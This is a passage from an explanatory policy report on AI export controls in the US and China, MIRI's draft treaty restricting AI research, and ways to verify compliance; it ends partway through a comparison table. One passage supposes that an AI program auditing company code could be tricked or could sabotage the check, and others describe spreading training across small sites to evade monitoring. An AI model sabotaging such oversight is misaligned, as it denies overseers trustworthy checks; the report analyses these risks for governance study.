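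The president would have trouble imposing a general ban on a model without Congress. His main power over foreign trade in an emergency comes from a 1977 law that Congress amended in 1988 to protect the exchange of "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied on that exception when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Model weights may not count as informational materials, but a researcher who shares them so others can check a finding would have a reasonable argument that they do. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new statute, as it did with TikTok in 2024. The government can also limit a ban to its own employees and contractors.

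In early December 2026, American export policy on AI was still mainly about hardware. The newest measure, from November, restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. CNA cites an estimate that such remote access could have provided about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Washington had apparently not replaced the withdrawn rule on model weights, and the export rules still did not cover papers, public code or open-weight models. But officials had shown with the June letter that they could act against a single closed model in an afternoon.

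### China's draft of October 2026

That summer, Chinese officials led by the Ministry of Commerce met AI developers and discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to a Reuters report summarised in *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). They also considered treating the theft or leaking of private AI technology as a national security offence.

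On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. China had added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The new draft goes much further. It would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, as the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explained in November.

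According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the exports China bans include programs that write and disguise malicious code well enough to attack government or defence systems, AI agents built for such systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of information in Chinese law. Exports that need a licence include tools that help find weaknesses in software, some chip designs, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

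For large language models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code, design or training methods of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, another word for weights;
- it ranks among the world's ten best on a measure such as general ability, safety, training efficiency or number of requests from users.

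The second test catches models that the first would miss. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk quotes, and the largest training runs had taken about 2 × 10²⁵. But four models had more than two trillion weights. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they favour a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its network for each token. One of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B from Alibaba, has about 2.4 trillion weights and, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, training it to the threshold would take

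10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 175 trillion, more than ten times the text that the Swiss model Apertus saw. A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a model slightly smaller than two trillion, as ChinaTalk notes.

The ranking test is the vaguest. The draft does not name a ranking body, and different rankings often disagree. A model could qualify because it is cheap and popular, even if it is not especially capable. A developer also can't know in advance whether its model will be in the top ten on the planned day of export.

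### Services, downloads and papers

The draft treats the same model differently depending on how foreigners access it. The Ministry of Commerce explained that the question is whether controlled technology leaves China. The following table combines the ministry's answers, which IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reprints, with Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis.

| Way of supplying a licensed-category model | Treatment under the draft |
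|---|---|
| Foreigners use it online through an app, website or programming interface | Not controlled |
| A small version runs on a phone or laptop abroad | Not controlled |
| The developer installs it in its own cloud abroad | Export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| A foreign customer receives the weights to run itself | Export, needs a licence |
| The developer posts the weights for everyone | Export, but eligible for an automatic licence |

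China's draft is almost the reverse of the American order in June. The order stopped foreigners from using two models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control. Under the draft, China would let foreigners use its best models freely but monitor who receives the weights.

Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry as saying that the draft would not cover technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper. This resembles the American exclusion for published information, but the treatment of unpublished findings is less clear. American rules expressly protect a manuscript on its way to a journal, while the Chinese statements promise automatic licences for open-source releases without explaining what a researcher must do to publish a new paper on a licensed method. The gap is wider for banned technologies,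 because the automatic licences would apply only to the licensed group. A Chinese security researcher who writes a strong program for generating malicious code might therefore be unable to publish it unless someone else already had.

The ministry said an automatic licence would let an export go ahead almost as soon as the developer reported it. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, is less sure. He writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no automatic licensing procedure for technology exports, and that the one it has long used for imported goods usually takes ten working days. He expects officials to monitor open releases rather than obstruct them, since open models are an important part of China's AI strategy. But once every release needs a licence, officials can delay a release by not issuing its licence. In 2025, Beijing's slow processing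 of export licences for rare earths held up supplies worldwide in this way.

Small groups would be far below the first two tests if they trained their own models. Eight H100s could not even hold a model with two trillion weights without heavy compression. They could still meet one of the other conditions:

- Fine-tuning a very large open model produces new weights that no one has published, and the result has just as many parameters as the original.
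- A clever method that makes a top-ten model run faster could count as part of that model's core technology. Colville gives the example of DeepInfer, a program that DeepSeek released four days after the announcement, and concludes that nobody can tell whether it would need a licence.
- A model trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, would need a licence whatever its size, unless the data were lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1% of the training set and met further conditions. A university group working with restricted health or mapping records might have to check this.

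Someone who posted the results openly would usually get a licence automatically, so the burden would be greater for someone who wanted to share them privately with a foreign collaborator. American law also treats publication more leniently than private sharing.

### What Chinese developers did next

The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies before making it, including transfers they had already begun. According to ChinaTalk, the form asks about exports made without a contract, which could include open-source releases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while the rules were still a draft, and thinks the government is collecting data before deciding what to license.

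DeepSeek and the Chinese developer MiniMax soon registered and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing deals, according to a state media account that IT之家 quotes. The government had an interest in publicizing these examples, but they suggest that registration did not stop open releases in the first week.

Some developers became more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg on 17 November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had weakened the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models. Alibaba also released its newest flagship model without the weights. The draft is a plausible reason, because it would ban the export of the strongest hacking tools, but the companies had other reasons too. Tencent's chief AI scientist said publicly that models would soon be able to do real harm. Alibaba had also kept an earlier top model closed in spring 2026, which Webster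 thought looked like business strategy because its Chinese rivals kept publishing theirs. Removing hacking material from the training data makes misuse harder, but one Chinese safety researcher told Bloomberg that no existing method removes the risk completely.

ChinaTalk points out that the draft also gives developers a reason to publish quickly, because anything published before the final rules take effect should count as public and be exempt from the controls. The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the changes as proposals, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final text.

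### Limits on Chinese researchers

The catalogue controls technology, but Chinese authorities have also put pressure on the people with expertise in it. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both stories relied on unnamed sources and concerned people at prominent companies, so they are poor evidence of how ordinary university researchers are treated.

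China has a clearer limit on publishing security research. Since September 2021, its rules have barred individuals and companies from publishing a software flaw before the maker has a fix, with a narrow exception. They also bar sharing unpublished details with foreigners other than the maker. An independent researcher in China who uses an AI agent to find flaws in foreign software can tell the maker, but cannot share the details with a colleague at a foreign university until they are public.

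### Whom the measures bind

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on large companies | Effect on independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rules on sharing technology | In force | Cover controlled methods that companies keep secret | Mostly excluded if they publish |
| American rule on model weights | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Would have covered the largest closed models | None |
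| Hawley's bill | Not passed | Would ban AI trade with and investment in China | Would ban much joint research and perhaps downloads |
| June order to Anthropic | Successor model released in September | Covered two models from one company | Lost access as users |
| China's draft catalogue | Proposed, with registration already required | Would cover the largest or highest-ranked models | Would cover some private sharing, security tools and models trained on sensitive data |

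Apart from Hawley's bill, these measures restrict companies much more than independent researchers. Companies own the very large models and keep the secrets that export law can protect. They also have customers, licences and foreign offices to lose, which is why Anthropic obeyed within hours.

Export controls do little to slow research within a country. An American hobbyist can share an unpublished training method with any other American, and the Chinese draft would not stop a researcher in Shanghai from sending one to Beijing. If a government fears that a method is dangerous in any country, requiring an export licence only delays its arrival abroad. Both governments treat AI mainly as something a rival might obtain, although the Chinese ministry also says it wants to keep AI under human control.

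### Why nobody can recall released weights

A company can turn off a closed model because every user depends on its machines. An open-weight model is a set of files. The weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, and over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, one person could copy them in

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. The copy is identical to the original, runs without an internet connection and does not report back to its developer. A government can order the developer to delete its own files and a website to stop hosting them, but it would have to find every computer and disk that holds a copy, many of them in other countries.

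In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent removal requests to websites that hosted copies, but the model was already circulating, and hobbyists went on to modify it.

Webster therefore thinks that withdrawing a released Chinese model would have no practical effect, though a company might remove it from its official pages to show obedience. The lawyers who drafted both countries' exclusions for published technology accepted the same limit. A government that wants to keep a model's weights from foreigners has to act before the developer uploads them, because afterwards it can stop only the release of later versions.

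## A draft treaty that would ban AI research

Export controls limit whom a researcher can tell about a method, but usually don't stop him from working on it at home. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop some of that work in every country. Its staff believe that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published MIRI's draft of an international agreement to prevent this. The draft's limits on training and hardware would mainly affect companies, but it would also ban some research, no matter how little hardware it needs.

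The draft treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and try to bring in every other country. They would keep the restrictions until researchers had learned to control such systems, which could take decades.

### Limits on training and hardware

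| Activity | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only approved methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
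| Keeping up to 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed without monitoring |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would let companies keep running these models but not train successors on that scale. The same rule would have stopped Apertus, the Swiss universities' open model, whose training used about six times the limit. EleutherAI's largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which works out at roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, so its developers would have needed permission from two governments.

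The hardware limit follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s run at half their peak speed for less precise, 8-bit arithmetic:

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

At that speed, the chips reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. At 40% of the H100's ordinary speed, they would take about 18 days and five years. Someone with legal hardware could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold within weeks without anyone noticing, but would need years to exceed the threshold for the outright ban.

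Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A shared campus system with hundreds of data-centre chips would be over the limit, so the university would have to declare it or move the chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

The draft also specifies how to count gaming cards. A group of chips exceeds the limit if either its combined speed or its combined memory is greater than that of 16 H100s. It would take 227 RTX 3090s to exceed the speed limit but only 54 to exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, and few hobbyists own close to 54.

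### The proposal to limit individuals to eight chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, propose a stricter limit on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would make it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They admit this would hamper a few people with interesting projects, but argue that setting the limit too low would do little harm, while setting it too high would lead to everyone's death.

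Judge Warren reasoned in much the same way about the hydrogen bomb article, and the argument has the same weakness here. It would justify a limit of four chips, or one, just as well as a limit of eight. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find, though officials could lower it to eight later.

Halving the limit would double the time someone needs to reach each training threshold, to about two weeks for the lower one and four years for the higher one. Halving it would do less to stop new methods, since about half of the innovations in Barnett's study would have been possible with eight H100s. Yudkowsky and Soares want a research ban in addition to the limit.

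### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

1. better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly" increase its abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing it needs;
2. methods for training across scattered machines that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored sites, and training methods designed to evade the computing thresholds;
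3. advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The rules on chips mostly concern large companies, but the rules on training methods could apply to a university group or a hobbyist, because Article VIII sets no minimum amount of computing. A person could train a small model without asking permission, but might still break the agreement by using the model to test a restricted method.

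A Research Controls division, part of the coalition's technical body, would sort restricted research into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which they would have to prevent. Article VIII does not assign any method to either category. Each member state would send a representative to the division, and researchers could ask it where the boundary lies. The United States and China could each veto its decisions. In an emergency the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

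An independent researcher would have little protection against a bad decision. The draft sets no deadline for the division to answer questions and lets only governments use its dispute procedure. The appeal judges who ruled for Daniel Bernstein in 1999 objected to similar faults in the licensing of encryption code.

The treaty would also bar governments from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research. Each country would set its own penalties. A footnote suggests that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher and colleagues think countries could start by restricting funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. In the United States, a ban on publication would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Four Supreme Court justices said in *Reid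 v. Covert* in 1957 that a treaty cannot free the government from the Constitution's limits, and courts have since accepted this.

The draft would allow research on particular uses of AI if it did not advance general abilities. It encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks. People could also keep using existing models, including open-weight ones, because Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop them.

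### Why the drafters would restrict research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they support it here because they expect limits on chips to fail without it.

Scher and colleagues' most concrete worry is steady algorithmic progress. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to about five after one year, and to a single RTX 3090 gaming card after five years, to have the same effect. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the limit would reach that level in three years. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong for governments to monitor home computers, so they would rather stop the research that could make those computers dangerous.

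Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Officials watching for gradual change would have little warning of another such invention. But if the new invention's advantage grew with the size of the training run, as the Transformer's does, people with small machines might discover it without recognising its importance.

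Finally, the drafters worry that someone will build powerful AI without deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that current AI depends on. They mention designs based on the brain and older systems that follow hand-written rules. People learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that more efficient methods exist. Nobody has shown that any of these alternatives could soon compete with deep learning, so this worry has the least evidence behind it. It still matters for independent research, because a method that needed few chips would make the hardware limits almost useless.

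### Five test cases

**A new optimiser.** An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. In 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan described one called Muon on his blog, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI later reported that it roughly halved the computing needed to train a language model. Article VIII gives no number for a "dramatic" reduction, so officials would have to decide whether a halving counts. A saving of 10% probably would not count, but ten such savings would together reduce the computing to about a third, which equals a year of the steady progress that the drafters want to stop. Their notes on the article are broader than its wording and would cover anything that might make AI more efficient to train. The draft would clearly bar anyone from using the optimiser in a training run above 10²² FLOP until the technical body had put it on a list of approved methods.

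Article VIII permits research for drug discovery, so most work on predicting the shapes of proteins would be legal. However, ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its developers would have needed an exemption from the training limits. The draft does not settle what happens when a method invented for proteins also improves chatbots. The two fields share many techniques. For example, AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein program, uses a variant of the Transformer.

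A compression method that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model to about a quarter of its size, so it can run on cheaper hardware. The method appears to be legal, because Article VIII restricts better ways to train models and this is a better way to run them. The drafters' notes suggest otherwise, because they include methods for running models in the progress that a ban must cover. An earlier version, published as *Article VIII* on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would clearly have restricted compression, because it covered any improvement in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". Officials could also argue that compression undermines the agreement's checks by letting people run powerful models outside monitored sites.

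**Interpretability work.** Interpretability researchers study how a model produces its answers. Article VIII does not directly restrict this work, but Yudkowsky and Soares warn that it could reveal how to build more efficient algorithms. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2022, when researchers at Stanford and elsewhere designed a language model called H3 with the help of small test puzzles. One of the puzzles came from interpretability work on how Transformers continue a repeated pattern. The draft would require governments to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries of restricted methods, but it does not specify whether the researcher could still publish the rest of the study.

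The draft comes closest to a firm answer on decentralised training. Article VIII names decentralised methods, and the hardware rule treats chips that work together over the internet as one group. The volunteers who trained Pluralis-8B on 330 machines would have exceeded the hardware limit. They would also have needed inspectors at the training site, although the project had no single site. A harder case would be several hospitals that train a diagnostic model together without sharing patient records. They could argue that their method would not help anyone build superintelligence, but someone else might be able to use it to train a general-purpose model.

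### The problem of defining banned research

The two versions of Article VIII show why the boundary is difficult to draw. The earlier version restricted any gain in efficiency, all research into AI beyond machine learning, and training methods designed for consumer hardware. Researchers could have told fairly easily when they were breaking it, but it would also have restricted many people who had no interest in superintelligence. The current version covers less but leaves more to officials, who would have to predict whether a method would help create a machine that nobody has built.

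At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on limits for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. They could name the experiments they wanted to stop, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Setting such limits is harder in AI, because a method for training one kind of model often works for another.

A ban could instead depend on what researchers intend. The blogger tsvibt points out in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* that courts already judge crimes such as murder partly by what the accused intended. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a person. A law based on intention could forbid anyone to set up a company to build AGI while leaving a protein researcher alone. But it would miss most of the work on optimisers, because the people who do it usually just want training to cost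 less.

MIRI has not settled which research an agreement should restrict, and Scher's later paper on checking compliance leaves the question open. Until someone answers it, a government could not tell independent researchers what they may do, and a parliament asked to approve the ban could not estimate how much science it would stop.

### Could governments abuse the ban?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse powers to monitor training and track researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. They also suggest safeguards, including narrow powers and public reporting.

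Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that states already ban chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. Their proposal would also bar governments from building superintelligence. They think a ban need not intrude on ordinary people more than nuclear weapons controls do, if it starts before further research makes serious AI development possible on a laptop.

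These are good replies to concerns about inspections of large data centres. A company with thousands of chips can expect regulation, and inspectors can check its machines without entering anyone's home. But the research ban exists because small experiments may also matter, and a government can detect those only by learning what people do on their own computers or say to one another. The comparison with nuclear weapons does not address this problem, since an amateur physicist has no plutonium for the police to look for. The draft details protections for whistleblowers but contains few for researchers whom officials wrongly suspect.

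### How much useful science would it stop?

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that the benefits of AI will make any long restraint politically unsustainable. Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which most countries could give up without losing anything their citizens used. Limits on AI could deprive people of better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and more accurate weather forecasts, so doctors and farmers might join AI companies in opposing the ban.

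The exemptions address part of this objection. A laboratory could keep improving a program that reads X-rays, and everyone could use the general models that exist when the agreement begins. But scientists also use general models to write software, search the literature and work on proofs. Better general models would help them more, and exemptions for particular uses would not allow anyone to train those. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss and think it is worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of extinction, though someone who thought the risk was one in a million could reasonably disagree.

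The loss also depends on how long the ban lasts. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that broad restrictions give up so many possible benefits that most proposals plan for an eventual end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their ban, including a research field that has been solving AI control problems for years and wide agreement that its methods work, but their draft treaty has no end date. Changes need the consent of both the United States and China, so either country could keep the restrictions in force even if every other member wanted to lift them.

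Another objection, from people who also fear superintelligence, is that researchers will learn to control advanced AI faster if they can experiment on stronger models and use them as assistants. Scher and colleagues reply that those models might be uncontrollable and that relying on them would be an irresponsible gamble. This is a reason to be cautious about building stronger models, but it does not show that decades of work on weaker ones would solve the problem. The draft does let the technical body exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, which might preserve some of this research.

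### Can a ban work when the knowledge is already public?

Koonin points out that anyone can read how to build a Transformer and how to estimate the effect of making a model larger. He argues that a determined person could do the research from a bedroom with only a credit card and a cloud computing account. He concludes that a treaty would restrain law-abiding countries while their rivals continued in secret.

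The draft does not depend on making researchers forget what they have read, which would be impossible. Public knowledge is enough to build something like today's models, but only with thousands of chips. Governments can often find these chips, and cloud companies can check who rents them, so Koonin underestimates how hard it is to hide AI development when he writes that it has no detectable footprint.

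His objection is stronger against the research ban. People who already know the published methods can try to improve them with a few chips, and many untested ideas are already in print. Scher expects fear of prosecution to reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls the estimate speculative. tsvibt also thinks a ban would slow research even if people could evade it, because researchers generally want to work on things they can publish. Both arguments apply better to professionals than to hobbyists who post under false names. Scher and colleagues can reasonably claim that a ban would slow progress, but they have not shown that it would stop discoveries that need only one person and one machine.

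Koonin also doubts that states would keep their promises. He compares AI to greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to limit before missing their targets when the costs became clear. AI also offers military advantages, so cheating would be more tempting. Scher and colleagues answer that a country that secretly built superintelligence would endanger itself along with everyone else. This is a good reason to comply only if leaders believe they could not control what they had built. If they expected to control it, they would still see the usual advantage in cheating.

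### Would any government agree to it?

Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to adopt their agreement and propose reaching it in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI cyberattacks on essential services such as power grids and hospitals. Later they would exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and tell each other before large training runs. They would then negotiate limits on training and research while jointly testing ways to check compliance. MIRI adds that policies often lack support until a crisis or a public campaign suddenly makes them possible.

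Public opinion has moved a little in this direction. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including AI researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. But people are more willing to sign a general statement than to accept a law that might forbid a neighbour's experiments, and the signatories did not have to say which research they would stop.

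The staged plan makes sense for the limits on large training runs, because each step could be useful even if the next is never taken. It is less convincing for Article VIII, since the early stages would do little to settle which methods the ban should cover. American policy is still far from the draft. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models set up only a voluntary scheme, and Koonin notes that the order expressly bars its use to require licences.

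## How compliance with a research ban could be checked

A government that gave up part of its own AI research would want to know whether its rivals had done the same. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but an experiment on eight chips leaves almost no outward trace. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, published in August 2025, Scher called checking a research ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan. In June 2026 he published a catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance, and warned that some are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable.

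### Three kinds of violator

Scher has three kinds of people in mind who might break a ban:

- A secret state project would have good security and perhaps hidden data centres, and inspectors might not know that it exists.
- A known company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, has the skill to do banned research but usually obeys the law. It could go on selling its existing models. Scher also puts Prime Intellect here, so a small independent firm could face the same checks as a giant.
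- A rogue academic, or anyone else with few resources, might continue out of conviction. Scher expects such people to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a wholly new approach to AI.

His catalogue has four groups of mechanisms, and each works only under certain conditions.

| Group | Mechanisms | What officials need before they can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | A suspect, an informer or a clue |
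| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | An organisation or researcher on a register |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | Chips whose location they know |
| Limiting spread | 3 | Models or methods that are not yet public |

### How many people officials would have to watch

The burden of surveillance depends on who could make an important discovery. Scher and colleagues started with the contributor lists for six leading models, which range from 168 names for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and total 2,708. After allowing for companies that publish no such list, they estimated that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. A much smaller group may be essential. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

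Wider definitions produce much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ about a million. Several million people, perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate of the number of relevant people.

The next table shows what the choice would mean if officials interviewed everyone once a year. It assumes that each interviewer completes 400 interviews a year and wrongly suspects 1% of innocent people.

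| Whom officials interview | People | Interviewers | Innocent people suspected each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 13 | 50 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 175 | 700 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | 10 million | 25,000 | 100,000 |

A small agency could handle the first two groups. But a list of company staff would not have included kaiokendev, the hobbyist whose method for handling longer texts helped lead to one that DeepSeek used. To be confident of including people like him, a government would have to watch millions of people, almost none of whom will ever discover anything that a ban would cover.

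Better lie detection, which Scher also lists, would not remove the problem of false accusations when violators are rare. The US National Research Council illustrated this in 2003 with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A polygraph test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag nearly 1,600 loyal employees. Scher accepts that polygraphs are unreliable and suggests using them only to decide whom to investigate further.

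Governments could also make banned work less tempting by paying researchers to do something else. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up a centre in Moscow that funded peaceful projects for former Soviet weapons scientists, partly so that no other state would hire them. That worked best for people who needed a salary, so it would be less effective with hobbyists who already have one and experiment in the evenings.

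### Finding secret projects

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most effective at finding a covert project. His model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also cancel any contract that stops an employee from reporting a violation and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

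An insider can reveal a great deal about a secret research programme, but a government may have to wait years for one to come forward. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s while secretly employing tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a laboratory director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A lone academic, however, may have no colleague who could report him. If rewards depended on the size of the penalty, informers would also have little reason to report someone without money.

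Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring, chip rentals and messages between known experts. They have searched for secret weapons programmes in similar ways, but Scher admits that AI research is harder to detect because chips are its only distinctive physical input and it needs few of them. Agencies can also raise false alarms. British agencies said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons that nobody could find, and Britain then commissioned the official review of weapons intelligence, published in 2004, that Scher cites.

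Public sources are more useful against amateurs. The International Atomic Energy Agency reads published scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI inspectorate could search papers, code and blogs in the same way. It would find people who publish on principle, though by then anyone could have copied their methods.

If officials suspected a particular site, they could ask for an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand one at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse, but no state has ever used this power. MIRI's draft treaty would give inspectors access within 24 hours, but it is weaker in one important respect, because the treaty's executive council would have to agree by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of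 its own secret project.

The draft would also limit inspections to 20 a year in each country. That might be enough for suspected data centres, but domestic police would have to handle individuals.

### Monitoring known organisations

Inspection would be much easier at a company that had declared itself. Inspectors could work there permanently, as federal inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor in a former AI laboratory could question staff and compare their answers with the records. The auditor's job would still be harder than a nuclear inspector's, because a nuclear plant's design seldom changes, while an auditor would have to notice one new training method among thousands of routine code changes.

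Scher therefore favours automated review. An AI program would read a company's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors would not see the company's trade secrets. Many programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. It would be difficult to prove that the program saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. The program might also make mistakes or sabotage the check.

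A third option is to make researchers register their plans before they begin and submit their results before they publish. Ethics boards already review plans for experiments on people. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, and people who skipped it would find it harder to claim they had misunderstood the rules. But researchers often can't predict what they will find, so an approved project could still produce a banned method.

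Registration could cover a named academic as well as a company. Most of the other mechanisms in this group require an employer to let auditors in, keep records or install software. A university could do these things for its professors, but a hobbyist has nobody to do them.

### Checking declared chips

Someone who discovers a better training method on a few hidden chips still needs a large cluster to make full use of it. Inspectors could require anyone training a model on monitored chips to submit the code, and check that it contains no new method that matters to frontier AI. This wouldn't stop a lone academic from making the discovery, but it could stop a company from profiting from it. Scher considers this check especially valuable. The check would fail if a state also had enough secret chips for the large training run.

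Inspectors could also measure what chips are doing without reading the data on them. MIRI describes a program that detects AI training from signs such as memory use and power consumption. Cloud companies offer similar tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Inspectors can use the measurements to distinguish training a model from running one, but the draft treaty would allow small training runs, so an inspector who saw one would still have to find out whether it was testing a banned method.

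For models that can do research themselves, Scher suggests scanning users' requests and the models' answers. AI companies already do this to catch people asking for help with weapons. But users can disguise what they want, and a company would find it hard to prove to a foreign inspector that it had scanned everything.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which Scher co-wrote, describes workable ways to check data centres, but also technical and political barriers that are likely to hinder checks on some other uses of AI. A violator with enough money might be able to hide even large-scale training. MIRI reports a simulation in which a developer passes 10²⁶ FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware, spread over sites too small to trigger monitoring. That would be affordable for a state but not for a lone academic.

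### Limiting the spread of models and methods

The last group of measures would deny violators what they need. An agreement could ban training models capable of AI research. In Scher's example, computer code could make up no more than 5% of the training data, and the finished model would have to score below a limit on tests of research ability. But no test can currently establish the full extent of a model's abilities, and a limit on new models would not affect models people have already downloaded.

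If a company did build such a model, governments could forbid it to release the weights and require it to protect them better against theft. Scher compares this to the controls on "intrusion software" adopted in 2013 by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. Security researchers complained that the wording covered tools and information they exchanged to repair flaws, and the members narrowed it in 2017. A restriction on AI models could similarly hinder outsiders who test them. Scher also doubts that company security would stop a well-funded state from stealing the weights.

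These limits affect lone academics without anyone having to watch them, because they can't use models they can't obtain. The following table shows roughly how well the main mechanisms would work against each kind of violator.

| Mechanism | Secret state project | Known company | Lone academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Good if an insider dares to speak | Good | Poor without colleagues |
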